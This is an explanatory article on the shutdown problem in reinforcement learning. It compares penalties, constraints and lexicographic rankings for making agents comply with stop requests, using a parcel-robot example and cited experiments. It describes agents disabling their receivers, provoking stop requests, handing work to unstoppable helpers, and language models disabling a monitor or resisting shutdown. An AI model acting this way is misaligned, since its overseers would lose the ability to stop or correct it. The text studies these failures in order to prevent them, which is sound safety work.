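# Ranking shutdown compliance above task reward in reinforcement learning: constrained and lexicographic methods

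## What it means to rank stopping above the task

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training software by trial and error. A program (the agent) takes actions, a numerical signal (the reward) scores the results, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program so that it collects more reward. If the reward scores only how well the agent does its job, the agent can often collect more by continuing after its operator has told it to stop. In AI safety, the shutdown problem is how to design agents that stop when told to and still do useful work the rest of the time. One group of methods addresses it by ranking compliance with the stop instruction above the job in the training objective.

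### Basic terms

At every step, the agent is in some state, which includes everything about the situation that affects what can happen next, and it picks an action. Its policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state. In modern systems, the policy is often a neural network. The action, together with chance, produces the next state and a reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length survey, uses the standard name "Markov decision process" for this arrangement when the agent observes the full state. A stop request is part of the state, so a policy can prescribe different actions before and after the request arrives, provided that the agent can perceive it.

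An episode is one run from a starting state to an end. Murphy describes the end as a terminal state, which leads only back to itself and gives zero reward from then on. An agent that shuts down enters such a state, so it forgoes any task reward it had yet to collect.

The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step onwards, with later rewards scaled down by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

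G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

In Murphy's example, with a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the agent prefers the quicker route. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. One can also read 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at each step. This reading covers only endings that don't depend on what the agent does, so it doesn't model a stop request, which the agent may be able to ignore or prevent. For tasks of known length, γ can be 1.

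The same policy earns different returns on different runs because chance affects every episode. Standard reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average over all possible runs, weighted by their probability. Most of the trouble with stopping arises because this objective is a single number, so a gain in one respect can offset a loss in another, and because it is an average, so a common good outcome can offset a rare bad one.

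### The shutdown problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave the problem its usual form. They called a system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it, and they took a shutdown button as the smallest case worth studying. In their model the agent acts once, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts once more. They wanted a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes, which plays the part that return plays in reinforcement learning) that meets five conditions:

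1. It favours shutting down once someone has pressed the button.
2. It gives the agent no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It gives the agent no incentive to press the button itself, or to bring the press about in some other way.
4. It favours building sub-agents and successors only if these obey shutdown commands too.
5. In all other respects, it has the agent pursue its ordinary task.

The bans on preventing and on causing the button press are hard to satisfy together. Suppose the function gives the agent a fixed reward for shutting down after a press. Soares and colleagues proved that if the reward is too low, the agent will give up some task value to make the press less likely, for instance by deceiving the programmers. If it is too high, the agent will give up task value to make the press more likely, and an agent that cannot reach the button may do something harmful so that the programmers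 press it. The agent has no incentive to influence the press when the reward equals what it could have earned by continuing to work, but that amount changes. If the task goes better than expected, a fixed reward that was balanced at the start becomes too low.

They then tried a correction term that recalculates the balance for each action, but it failed in two other ways. An agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery would not give up any value, however little, to make the machinery respond to the button. The agent could also gain by rigging the button. In their example, a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent on heads and nothing on tails, so watching the toss has an expected value of 5. Building a small arm that presses the button on tails raises the expected value to 10, because the correction credits every press with the average value of the unpressed cases, which are now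 all heads. The paper ends without a utility function that meets all five conditions.

Soares and colleagues asked whether an agent that has begun to put up a building should let go of its heavy machinery as soon as it is told to stop, even if that endangers people nearby. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) leaves room for such choices in his definition of shutdown compliance. He starts from a shorter definition by Elliott Thornley, a fellow philosopher, in which the agent shuts down when someone presses a button, tries neither to prevent nor to cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thorstad replaces the button with a request, which can come by any channel. He limits the duty to specified circumstances, C, because the desirable shutdown behaviour may vary with the circumstances. He also drops the ban on causing the request, since he does not assume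 that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe does wrong by encouraging its own shutdown. For his paper's argument, he defines C as the circumstances in which the agent's actions would lead to existential catastrophe.

That setting suits his purpose, which is to test arguments that AI threatens human survival, but it would be a poor specification for an engineer. A delivery robot could ignore every stop request and still pass, as long as none of its deliveries threatened human survival. Still, every stop rule has a C, written down or not, that determines which acts of disobedience count as violations. Dropping the ban on causing requests is harder to defend outside catastrophes, because an agent rewarded for stopping may provoke requests to collect the reward. The stricter notion of stop compliance keeps the ban. A stop request is an authorised instruction to cease operating, given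 by button, message or other channel. An agent complies if it ceases when the request arrives and has neither blocked nor provoked it.

### The parcel example

As an example of the conflict, suppose an agent delivers one parcel per episode and receives a stop request along the way in 10% of episodes.

| Episode | Task reward | Stop cost |
|---|---|---|
| No request | 10 | 0 |
| Request, agent obeys | 2 | 0 |
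| Request, agent ignores it | 10 | 1 |

One can think of the 2 as partial credit for the distance covered. The stop cost is a separate signal, equal to 1 for each violation and 0 otherwise. For now, it only counts violations and does not affect the agent's reward. There is no discounting.

Let x be the share of requests that the policy ignores. Then:

expected reward = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × [10x + 2(1 − x)] = 9.2 + 0.8x

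expected stop cost = 0.1x

A policy that obeys every stop request (x = 0) earns an average reward of 9.2. One that ignores half of them (x = 0.5) earns 9.6, with an expected stop cost of 0.05, and one that ignores them all (x = 1) earns 10, with an expected stop cost of 0.1. Expected reward rises with x, so maximizing reward alone leads to x = 1.

This derivation does not assume that the agent wants to survive or has a concept of being switched off. The effect comes entirely from the 8 points the agent loses by obeying. If obeying also gave a reward of 10, every value of x would give the same expected reward. Making requests rarer does not remove the incentive. If they occur in one episode in a thousand, the slope falls from 0.8 to 0.008, but x = 1 is still optimal. Discounting makes obeying the better choice only when the delivery is far enough away. If obeying gives its reward of 2 immediately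 and the delivery gives its reward of 10 some steps later, then with γ = 0.99 ignoring the request is still better when the delivery is up to 160 steps away.

It is not enough for an agent to obey the requests that reach it, because it may gain reward by blocking them. In the same example, suppose that training has fixed x at 0 and that the agent can disable its receiver at the start of an episode, which reduces its reward by 0.5. It then earns 9.5 with the receiver off, compared with 9.2 with the receiver on, and its record still shows no ignored requests. Disabling the receiver increases the agent's total reward whenever the reduction is less than 0.8.

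How far the example applies to real agents is disputed. Soares and colleagues held that almost any utility function gives an agent an incentive to prevent its own shutdown, since it can score higher if it keeps operating. Thorstad replies that this claim needs assumptions about the agent's other goals and their weights, because an agent whose goals include respect for human preferences may choose to stop. He adds that a request to stop is evidence that carrying on may turn out badly. Both points are fair, but the parcel example excludes them by construction. Its reward covers only the delivery, and ignoring a request yields 10 whether or not the operator had a good reason for it. If the request had come with news that pushed the value of carrying on below 2, an agent maximizing reward alone would have stopped. The example therefore models cases where the reward leaves out the operator's reason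 for intervening. Such cases seem common enough to worry about, since operators mostly step in when something unplanned has happened.

### Putting stopping first

A penalty subtracts a set amount from the reward for every unit of stop cost. A constraint leaves the task reward unchanged and allows only policies whose expected stop cost stays within a budget. A strict ranking maximises the stop objective first and uses task reward only to choose among the policies that tie for best on that objective. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) develops learning algorithms for this kind of ranking.

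Only the strict ranking fully puts stopping above the task. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), a paper on the foundations of such rankings, explains that an infinitesimal gain on the first objective beats a large gain on the second. In the parcel example, x = 0 would remain the answer even if ignoring a request earned ten million instead of 10. The task still affects the choice when options are equally good on the first objective. In the paper's four-step planning problem, the best policy from one starting point gives up a high reward for a safer route, but from another, where the two routes are equally safe, it pursues the reward.

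Soares and colleagues noted that an agent required to keep its successors stoppable above all else might use significant resources checking and rechecking that it could shut down. They also doubted penalties, because an agent penalized for deceiving its programmers still has a reason to search for ways of influencing them that fall outside the definition of deception. Constraints and rankings have the same problem, since they also rely on a stop cost that somebody had to define, and none of these methods counts an act that the definition misses.

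The choice of remedy determines which policy the objective ranks highest, but not which policy training finds or how that policy behaves in conditions it never met in training. These three questions are easily confused. In the parcel example, the objective may rank x = 0 first while training, with a stop request in only a tenth of its episodes, settles at x = 0.03. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes a design that ranks deference to the operator above the task, and separates two sources of error: the distance between the learned objective and the intended one, and the shortfall of the agent's policy from the best available. Its guarantee assumes that the first error stays small over every possible history, and new conditions put that assumption in doubt. An agent that has learned to obey a button may later receive its stop request as a typed message,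 and the value of x from training need not hold there. Current language models give some reason for concern: *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that some keep working even after verifying an authorised stop request, and that compliance in one setting may not carry over to another.

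## Turning the stop requirement into a training signal

To train an agent on the stop cost, a designer must first define it in a form a program can compute. The definition has to specify when a request counts as made, when the agent counts as stopped, and which other acts count as violations. A mistake in it does more damage the higher the cost ranks, because the task reward can still outweigh a badly written cost with a small weight but can never outweigh one ranked strictly above it.

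### Three faulty signals

Suppose the stop cost counts only requests that reach the agent. The agent can then avoid the cost by disabling the receiver, as before. If disabling it reduces task reward by 0.1 instead of 0.5, the agent earns 9.9, compared with 9.2 for obeying every request. Both policies have a stop cost of zero, so a strict ranking compares them by task reward and picks the one that disables the receiver.

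With no stop cost, the agent would have left the receiver on, because ignoring requests earns 10. If the designer subtracts λ for each unit of stop cost, ignoring requests earns 10 − 0.1λ, which is less than the 9.9 from turning the receiver off once λ exceeds 1. Raising the penalty therefore leads the agent to turn the receiver off, and the operator sees a record with no violations.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) tested a version of this case in a gridworld, a small simulated map that the agent crosses tile by tile. The route to the target crossed a tile that triggered a shutdown request 90% of the time, unless the agent had first pressed a button that disabled the tile. Agents that could refuse requests pressed the button in 11% of cases on one version of the map and never on another. When Hudson removed the option of refusing, these figures rose to 62.5% and 79.7% respectively,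 and almost no agent shut down on request. Each figure covers 64 trained agents. All of them had first practised on example routes, some of which included pressing the button, so the results apply to agents that have already learned how to block requests and don't measure how often an agent would discover this unaided.

A designer might instead reward obedience, with a bonus w for each request the agent obeys. Suppose the robot can provoke a request at any time, say by steering towards a pavement until the operator steps in. Ignoring all requests still earns 10. Plain obedience, which means obeying only the requests that come anyway, earns 9.2 + 0.1w. Provoking a request in every episode and obeying it earns 2 + w. Ignoring is best when w is below 8, and provoking is best when w is above 8. At 8 all three policies earn 10, so no bonus makes plain obedience the single best policy. This is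 a small example of the balancing problem that Soares and colleagues proved. A penalty of 0.9 for provoking a request makes plain obedience best, but only in the narrow range of w between 8 and 9. Strictly ranking obeyed requests above task reward has the same effect as an unlimited w. Provoking yields one obeyed request per episode instead of 0.1, so the agent provokes one every time and its task reward falls to 2.

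The experimental evidence for provocation is weaker than for blocking. In the same gridworld, Hudson gave some agents a reward of 128 for shutting down on request, against 32 for reaching the target. Their best policy was to step back onto the tile until a request came, but the trained agents continued to the target. The incentive did affect behavior in a second experiment, where agents picked fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered an update to their policy. Agents with a large reward for accepting updates often left the ripe fruit next to them and headed for the supervised fruit.

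The easiest signal to compute is a penalty for every step the agent runs, whether or not anyone has asked it to stop. If a robot earns 10 for a delivery that takes 20 steps, a penalty of 0.1 per step reduces its total to 8, and it still sets out. Once the penalty exceeds 0.5 per step, the robot does better by shutting down at the start. If avoiding the penalty ranks strictly above task reward, the robot shuts down at once, however valuable the parcel. The preference for stopping therefore has to depend on whether a request was made, which can also be proved.

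### Building a better stop cost

*Absolutist AI* (2023) argues that it is nearly impossible to balance an agent's preferences so that it is indifferent to the shutdown button. It instead proposes giving the agent a duty to comply when the button is pressed and a duty not to interfere with whether it is pressed. The agent may still prefer that nobody presses it. For a training signal, this suggests separate costs for disobeying and for interfering, and no bonus for obeying.

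The cost for disobeying needs a deadline, so the agent incurs a cost of 1 if it is still operating a set number of steps after it receives a stop request. Heavy machinery on a building site often needs some time to stop, and *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) notes that a system running an electricity network often does too. But the deadline has to be short compared with the job. With a 20-step deadline, a robot that receives a request 4 steps into a 20-step delivery can finish the delivery without incurring the cost.

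It is safer to start the clock when the robot receives the stop request, and penalize interference separately, than to start it when the operator sends the request. If the clock started at sending, the robot would no longer gain by disabling its receiver. In the parcel example, the expected stop cost of disabling it would rise from zero to 0.1. But this would also penalize the robot for ordinary radio failures. If one request in a hundred gets lost, a perfectly obedient robot has an expected cost of 0.001, while a robot that shuts itself down before leaving the depot has a cost of zero, so a strict ranking places the robot that never leaves above the obedient one.

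A list of forbidden acts would miss any channel that its author overlooked, as Hudson points out, so the charge for interference should fall on the effect. The relevant effect is a change in the chance that the operator sends a request, or in the chance that a request gets through:

interference cost = | chance after the agent's action − chance after a reference action |

In the parcel example, disabling the receiver lowers the chance that a sent request is received from 1 to 0, for a cost of 1. Provoking a request raises the chance that one is sent from 0.1 to 1, for a cost of 0.9. Obeying the requests that come has a cost of 0, so a strict ranking puts it first, with a task reward of 9.2.

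This penalty for interference also avoids a theorem by Thornley, which Thorstad sets out. The theorem concerns an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, lower the chance of a press, or raise it. Under Thornley's assumptions, an agent that prefers what follows when nobody presses the button will reliably prevent the press, and an agent with the opposite preference will press the button itself. One assumption is that the agent doesn't care how it treated the button as long as the results are the same, which no longer holds when interference is penalized.

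It is hard to choose the reference action and estimate the two chances. One of the five terms in Nayebi's design handles part of this by comparing, before and after the agent acts, its belief that the off-switch works. This requires no model of the operator. However, the term measures belief, so an agent that cuts a wire without realising that the wire feeds the receiver gets no penalty. Over many steps, a before-and-after comparison would also penalise the agent for a receiver that failed by itself, while a comparison with doing nothing would not.

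The chance that the operator sends a stop signal is even harder to handle, because good work changes it. Careful driving gives the operator fewer reasons to intervene, while reporting a broken wheel gives more. Penalizing the robot for either would be perverse, and under a strict ranking it would sacrifice deliveries to avoid the penalty. One fix is to measure changes in this chance against a reference robot that does the job competently and reports its faults honestly, although somebody then has to specify that robot.

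Causal indifference, one of the methods that Carey and Everitt analyse, avoids estimating these chances. It scores each policy in two imagined runs, one in which the designer forces a request to occur and one in which the designer forces there to be none:

score = task reward in the run without a request − penalty for failing to shut down in the run with one

In the parcel example, obeying scores 10, disabling the receiver scores 9.9 minus the penalty, and shutting down at once scores 0. Provoking requests gains nothing because the designer has already fixed whether a request comes. Unlike the correction term that Soares and colleagues tried, causal indifference gives the agent a reason to ensure that the machinery it builds can still be stopped, but the agent still has no reason to tell the operator about a broken wheel.

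Hudson changes the task reward instead. The agent may refuse any request without penalty, but its reward for each action is the return it could expect if it refused, plus a small bonus for accepting. It also maximises only the immediate reward (γ = 0), so it has no later reward to protect. In the parcel example, setting off normally is worth 10 plus the bonus and disabling the receiver first is worth 9.9 plus the bonus, so the agent does better by leaving the receiver on. In the gridworld, agents trained this way shut down in 89% and 92% of cases, about as often as the tile sent requests. Hudson also tested the idea through prompts, giving three language models coding tasks they could pass only by cheating, with a monitor that would shut them down if it caught them. When told how to disable the monitor, the models did so 73% of the time on average with the ordinary goal and 1% with the modified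 goal. Hudson acknowledges that the method does not discourage blocking that doesn't lower the agent's reward.

An agent can also stop on time while something it started carries on. The robot might hand its parcel to a drone that takes no stop requests, then shut down promptly, earning a reward of 10 with no recorded violation. Carey and Everitt count the system as shut down only when its sub-agents have shut down too. The deadline should likewise count as met only when the sub-agents have stopped. Carey and Everitt also separate the decision to obey from the shutdown itself, since an agent with an unstoppable helper can decide to obey and still fail to shut down. Hudson adds a penalty for creating such a helper, larger than the gap between the best and worst action values, so that no task gain can outweigh it. Which actions count as creating an agent is still an open question. As a stopgap,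 Hudson suggests counting actions that train a neural network on a goal that resists updates, but this would miss an agent that hires an existing service.

| Part of the stop cost | What to measure | Counterfactual comparison? |
|---|---|---|
| Late stop | Time of receipt and time of stopping | No |
| Changed chance of receipt | Whether a test request gets through, and whether it would have after the reference action | Yes |
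| Changed chance of sending | How likely the operator is to send a request, given the agent's conduct and given the reference conduct | Yes |
| Sub-agents | Everything the agent has started, and whether each part stops | Only for parts that no request has yet reached |

Simulation makes the comparisons easier, since a designer can replay the same moment with a different action. With a physical robot, test requests can show whether the channel works now, but the designer needs a model to estimate whether it would work if the robot had acted differently.

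### Keeping forced stops out of what the agent learns

People will sometimes stop an agent by force while it is still learning, and the learning algorithm may treat those stops as part of the task. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, the operator shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, for a reward of 0. These shutdowns give the robot more reason to stay indoors, although nobody intended that.

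"Safely Interruptible Agents" treats an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy rather than as part of its environment. The operator's override replaces the agent's chosen action with another, such as standing still. A learning method is safely interruptible if, despite repeated overrides, the policy it learns approaches the one that would be best if no override ever happened again.

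Q-learning already has this property, and another standard algorithm, SARSA, lacks it. Both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s, and after each step they move it towards a target:

Q-learning target: r + γ max Q(s′, a′), taken over all actions a′ available in the next state s′

SARSA target: r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that actually came next

Q-learning is off-policy, meaning that it can learn the value of the best policy while the agent follows another. If an override forces the robot to stop, Q-learning's update target still uses the best action the robot could have taken. SARSA is on-policy, so it learns the value of what the agent actually does, including any overrides.

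Suppose an override stops the parcel robot in nearly every episode with a request. SARSA's estimate for setting off normally approaches 9.2, and its estimate for disabling the receiver first is 9.9, so the robot learns to disable it. With Q-learning, the estimate for setting off normally is 10, so the robot leaves the receiver on. Orseau and Armstrong fix SARSA by drawing the a′ in its target from the agent's own policy, regardless of the action the override forced.

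The proofs for both algorithms assume a finite set of states, each reachable from every other, and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often. The override therefore can't work every time during learning. The probability that it works may approach 1, but slowly enough for the agent to keep exploring. In the parcel example, the robot has to carry on after some stop requests to learn that carrying on is worth 10. This requirement is awkward for a dangerous machine trained outside a simulator.

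Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that an on-policy algorithm can ignore overrides just as Q-learning does. Their example, Virtual Sarsa, draws a′ from the agent's own policy in the same way. An algorithm's response to overrides depends on whether the objective it settles on includes their effect, not on whether it is off-policy. The objective of evolution strategies, which vary whole policies and favour those that collect the most reward, does include that effect. In a gridworld with an off-switch, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while ordinary SARSA and an evolution strategy learned to disable it.

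An algorithm that ignores overrides also ignores damage that changes its actions, unless the designer models that damage as part of the environment. In a second gridworld, the agent could drink a bottle of whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank it, while the two algorithms that had disabled the off-switch avoided it.

Safe interruptibility covers much less than stop compliance. The override does the stopping, so the result doesn't apply when a request arrives as a message that the agent itself must act on. It removes the incentive that interruptions create to tamper with the receiver, but not other incentives: if switching the receiver off saved battery power worth 0.1, a Q-learning agent would value doing so at 10.1 and switch it off. And because the agent learns to act as if no further interruption will come, it has no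 reason to keep its helpers stoppable. Orseau and Armstrong noted that scheduled interruptions, for which an agent ought to prepare, may need a completely different solution. They also left open whether methods that search directly over policies can easily be made safe. The evolution strategy's behaviour in the off-switch test shows that at least one such method isn't safe as it stands.

### When obeying also benefits the operator

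An agent can obey every request and still do harm if nobody asks it to stop in time. Carey and Everitt give three conditions that together rule out such harm on average. They write U for the value of the outcome to the human, where 0 is neutral.

- **Obedience:** if the human requests shutdown, the agent and its sub-agents shut down with probability 1. This must hold even for requests that the human would not normally make.
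- **Vigilance:** the human requests shutdown whenever, on the information available, stopping has a higher expected U than letting the agent continue. The agent has to ensure that this holds, so it may not deceive the human about anything that bears on the decision.
- **Caution:** shutting the agent down always leaves the human with an expected U of at least 0.

A policy that meets all three conditions is called "shutdown instructable", and its expected U is provably at least 0. When stopping is better than continuing, a vigilant human asks the agent to stop, and an obedient agent does. In all other cases, the outcome is at least as good as stopping. The human therefore does at least as well as by always shutting the agent down, and caution guarantees that always shutting it down gives an expected U of at least 0.

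Caution rules out behavior that the other two conditions allow. For example, a parcel robot could lock the depot with a code that only it holds, so that the operator faces a loss of 5 from stopping it and a loss of 3 from letting it continue. A vigilant operator would then let it continue, and the robot would never have to disobey.

Carey and Everitt give an algorithm that maximises task reward subject to three constraints: obedience, vigilance and caution. Obedience and vigilance must hold with probability one, so a budget that tolerates a few violations is not enough. A designer who has defined shutdown can encode obedience as a stop cost. But vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true values, and a designer who could write those down could train the agent on them directly. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as training the agent to explain the consequences of its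 plans, or favouring actions with small or reversible effects. They expect that some existing methods will not guarantee vigilance.

Instead of requiring the agent to obey stop requests, one could have it stop whenever it infers that stopping would be better for the human. This requires less supervision, but it fails in the cases where a stop request matters most. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) showed that agents that learn a person's values may ignore a shutdown command when their model of those values is wrong, and argued that a shutdown button is meant for cases where every other assurance has failed.

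Nayebi proves that obedience and benefit are independent in general. An agent can meet the shutdown conditions and still leave people worse off, or benefit them while resisting control. His guarantee of benefit assumes that the operator is vigilant and that shutdown is harmless. An operator responsible for two hundred parcel robots will not be vigilant about all of them, so the first assumption fails even if every robot obeys.

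## Choosing between a penalty, a constraint and a strict ranking

A designer who has a stop cost still has to combine it with the task reward. Write R(π) for the expected task reward of a policy π and S(π) for its expected stop cost, both averaged over the starting states that the agent meets. In this notation, the three objectives from the first section are:

- **Penalty:** maximise R(π) − λS(π), where λ is a fixed price per unit of stop cost.
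- **Constraint:** maximise R(π) among the policies with S(π) ≤ d, where d is the budget.
- **Strict ranking:** find the lowest S(π) that any policy can reach, then maximise R(π) among the policies that reach it.

Adding the constraint makes the problem a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). A strict ranking is usually called "lexicographic", after dictionary order, where the second letter matters only between words that share the first.

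Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, define the constraint and the ranking as orders over all policies. If at least one of two policies exceeds the budget, both orders put the one with the lower stop cost first. If both policies are within the budget, the ranking still puts the one with the lower stop cost first, but the constraint orders them only by task reward.

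### The parcel example under each objective

In the parcel example, a policy that ignores a share x of stop requests earns R = 9.2 + 0.8x and has a stop cost of S = 0.1x. Its penalised score is:

R − λS = 9.2 + (0.8 − 0.1λ)x

If λ is below 8, the score rises with x, so the best policy ignores every request, while above 8 it obeys every request. The threshold equals the 8 points of task reward that the robot loses each time it obeys. It doesn't depend on how often requests come, because rarer requests reduce the gain from disobeying and the expected penalty in the same proportion.

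With a budget of 0.01, x can be at most 0.1, because the budget limits violations per episode, not per request, and only a tenth of episodes contain a request. Task reward rises with x, so the best policy ignores one request in ten and earns 9.28. If requests came in just 1% of episodes, the same budget would let the robot ignore all of them.

A strict ranking gives x = 0 and a task reward of 9.2, and the designer has no number to set.

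| Objective | Setting | Share of requests ignored | Task reward | Stop cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | λ = 7 | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Penalty | λ = 9 | 0 | 9.2 | 0 |
| Constraint | d = 0.01 | 0.1 | 9.28 | 0.01 |
| Constraint | d = 0 | 0 | 9.2 | 0 |
| Strict ranking | none | 0 | 9.2 | 0 |

A budget of zero requires obedience with probability one, and it gives the same answer as the ranking whenever some policy has a stop cost of zero. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* illustrates this with an agent whose target lies beyond an unsafe region. Under the ranking or a zero budget, the agent goes around the region, while under a penalty or a larger budget it may go through to save distance. If no policy has a stop cost of zero, a zero budget has no solution, but the ranking still selects the policy with the lowest cost. Skalse and colleagues count this as an advantage of ranking, because the designer doesn't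 need to know beforehand how safe the agent can be.

Not every budget has an equivalent penalty, although a tighter budget and a higher penalty both discourage violations. In the parcel example, x = 0.1 is optimal under a penalty only when λ is exactly 8, and then every other x is optimal too. Szepesvári's *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) describes this as a general problem and compares it to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who picks at random, every strategy wins equally often, but only random play gives the opponent nothing to exploit if they change strategy. For the same reason, training with a constraint keeps adjusting λ instead of fixing it in advance.

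### Why a bonus of fixed size may be too small

In the parcel example, a penalty of 9 does exactly what a strict ranking does, so the ranking needs some further justification. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, offer one. In their model, a human has told a robot either to shut down or to stay on. The robot's act has two parts, whether it is on or off and what it does about its task. They want three things:

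- **D1:** after a command to shut down, blocking the shutdown is always worse than complying.
- **D2:** after a command to stay on, causing a shutdown is always worse than complying.
- **D3:** preferences between tasks don't depend on whether the robot is on or off, and the preference between on and off doesn't depend on the task.

Under the third condition, the command is an emergency stop whose value does not depend on the robot's current task. Together with standard assumptions about consistent preferences, this implies that the robot's utility is the sum of two numbers, one for whether it is on or off and one for the task.

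Suppose the number for being on or off did not depend on the command. Let g be the largest difference in value between any two tasks. D1 then requires being off to be worth over g more than being on, since otherwise a valuable enough task would justify blocking a shutdown. D2 requires being on to be worth over g more than being off. They contradict each other, so the robot's preference for being off has to depend on the command. The penalty for every running step in the previous section failed because it did not depend on the command.

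Benavoli and colleagues satisfy all three conditions with a bonus B, larger than g, that the robot receives whenever its state matches the command. The bonus for obeying in the previous section encouraged the robot to provoke requests, but this one doesn't, because the robot also earns it by staying on when nobody has asked it to stop. In the parcel example, obeying requests without provoking any earns 9.2 + B, provoking a request in every episode earns 2 + B, and ignoring every request earns 10 + 0.9B. The first policy is therefore best for any B above 8. In effect, the bonus is a penalty of B for each mismatch, with the same constant added to every policy's score.

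They warn against learning the bonus from examples of human choices. If the examples don't record the command, the robot learns to prefer whichever state people chose more often, regardless of what it is told. If the examples record the command but there are too few of them, the robot may comply on some tasks and not on others. They argue that it is safer to build the bonus in and learn only the value of the tasks.

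The bonus needed depends on how much reward the robot gives up by stopping. Suppose it has k parcels to deliver and receives a stop request on the way to the first. Obeying earns 2 and ignoring the request earns 10k, so the bonus has to exceed 10k − 2. That is 8 for one parcel, 98 for ten and 998 for a hundred. If k has no upper limit, no finite bonus is large enough for every case. Benavoli and colleagues connect this to an experiment by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, in which language models had a series of tasks to finish and some circumvented the shutdown instruction to carry on. Putting the instruction to allow shutdown in the system prompt, which normally takes precedence over the user's messages, evidently did not give it strict priority, since most models were more likely to resist when it was there.

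An infinite bonus for shutdown compliance doesn't work. A robot that complies would score infinity whether it delivers a parcel on time or late, so it would have no reason to prefer delivering on time. This has been proposed as an explanation for why it is hard to make an agent that is both useful and willing to shut down.

The paper keeps compliance and task value as separate numbers. The first is 1 if the robot's state matches the command and 0 if it doesn't, and the second is the value of its tasks. The second number counts only when the first numbers are equal. Obeying the command and earning 2, written (1, 2), therefore beats ignoring it and earning 1,000, written (0, 1000). Among robots that comply, (1, 10) still beats (1, 4). The term "non-Archimedean" in the paper's title refers to this arrangement. With ordinary numbers, enough small gains add up to more than any large one, but here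 no amount of task value adds up to one unit of compliance.

The argument applies only if the robot gains or loses the bonus once. Suppose the designer instead penalizes the robot for every parcel it delivers after a request. The total penalty then grows with the number of parcels, so a penalty of 10 per parcel is enough for any k. The designer still has to know the maximum value of a parcel, which a strict ranking doesn't require. A strict ranking is therefore most useful when nobody can set an upper limit on what the agent might gain by disobeying. Benavoli and colleagues leave how to implement such a ranking to future work.

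### The axiom that a strict ranking gives up

The standard theory of choice under uncertainty, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, seems to leave no room for two-level utilities. It concerns preferences between lotteries, meaning sets of outcomes with a probability attached to each, and has four axioms:

1. **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
2. **Transitivity:** if p is at least as good as q, and q is at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
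3. **Independence:** mixing two lotteries with a third, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of the two is better.
4. **Continuity:** if p is better than q and q is better than r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if they amount to maximising the expected value of a single number. Hausner showed in 1954 that, without continuity, preferences that satisfy the other three axioms still amount to maximising expected utility, but the utility is a list of numbers compared in lexicographic order. Someone with strictly ranked goals can therefore be as consistent as someone with a single reward function.

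Hausner's theorem does not determine how long the list has to be. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* adds an axiom called Safety First, under which two numbers are enough. The axiom singles out one unsafe outcome and requires any lottery with a chance of that outcome, however small, to be worse than every lottery with no chance of it. The first number then measures the probability of avoiding the unsafe outcome, and the second measures the expected value of everything else.

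Safety First is incompatible with continuity. In the parcel example, a delivery with no stop request is worth 10 and obeying a request is worth 2. Ignoring a request is a safety violation, which ranks below both. Continuity requires some gamble between the delivery and the violation to be exactly as good as a guaranteed 2. Under Safety First, no gamble meets this requirement, because any chance of a violation makes the gamble worse than the guaranteed 2, and with no chance of a violation it is a certain delivery, which is better.

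Under any finite penalty λ, the agent will still accept some risk of a violation in exchange for reward. With λ = 80, ignoring a request scores 10 − 80 = −70, so a 90% chance of a delivery and a 10% chance of a violation has an expected score of exactly 2. Raising λ to 8,000 lowers the violation chance that gives the same expected score to one in a thousand.

Under the Safety First utility, nothing that happens after the unsafe outcome can change the score, so an agent that has ignored one stop request has no reason to obey the next. A stop cost that adds 1 for each violation avoids this problem, and the paper's more general theory of ranked rewards allows such a cost.

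*Beyond Scalar Rewards* also proves that if a ranked problem has finitely many states and actions, some deterministic policy is best from every starting state, as in an ordinary problem. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state. The proof first solves the problem for the top objective alone, then removes every action that is not optimal for it. All the remaining policies tie on that objective, which leaves an ordinary problem with a single reward. The theorem assumes a discount factor below 1 for every objective, but the Safety First utility uses a factor of exactly 1 for safety, so that a late violation is as bad as an early one. For episodes of limited length, like the parcel deliveries, the same argument works without discounting if the state includes the number of steps left.

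A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) may have no single policy that is best for every distribution of starting states, because the best action in one state can depend on how often the agent starts in others. Szepesvári gives an example with two states, left and right. On the left, the agent can stay and earn nothing, or move right and earn 1 on the main reward and −1 on a second reward. On the right, it stays and earns 1 on both. Only immediate rewards count, and the second reward must average at least zero over the starting states. If the agent starts on the left half the time, it can always move right, because the second reward gained from starts on the right offsets the amount lost by moving. If it starts on the left three quarters of the time, the best policy stays there with probability 2/3. If it always starts on the left, it can never move.

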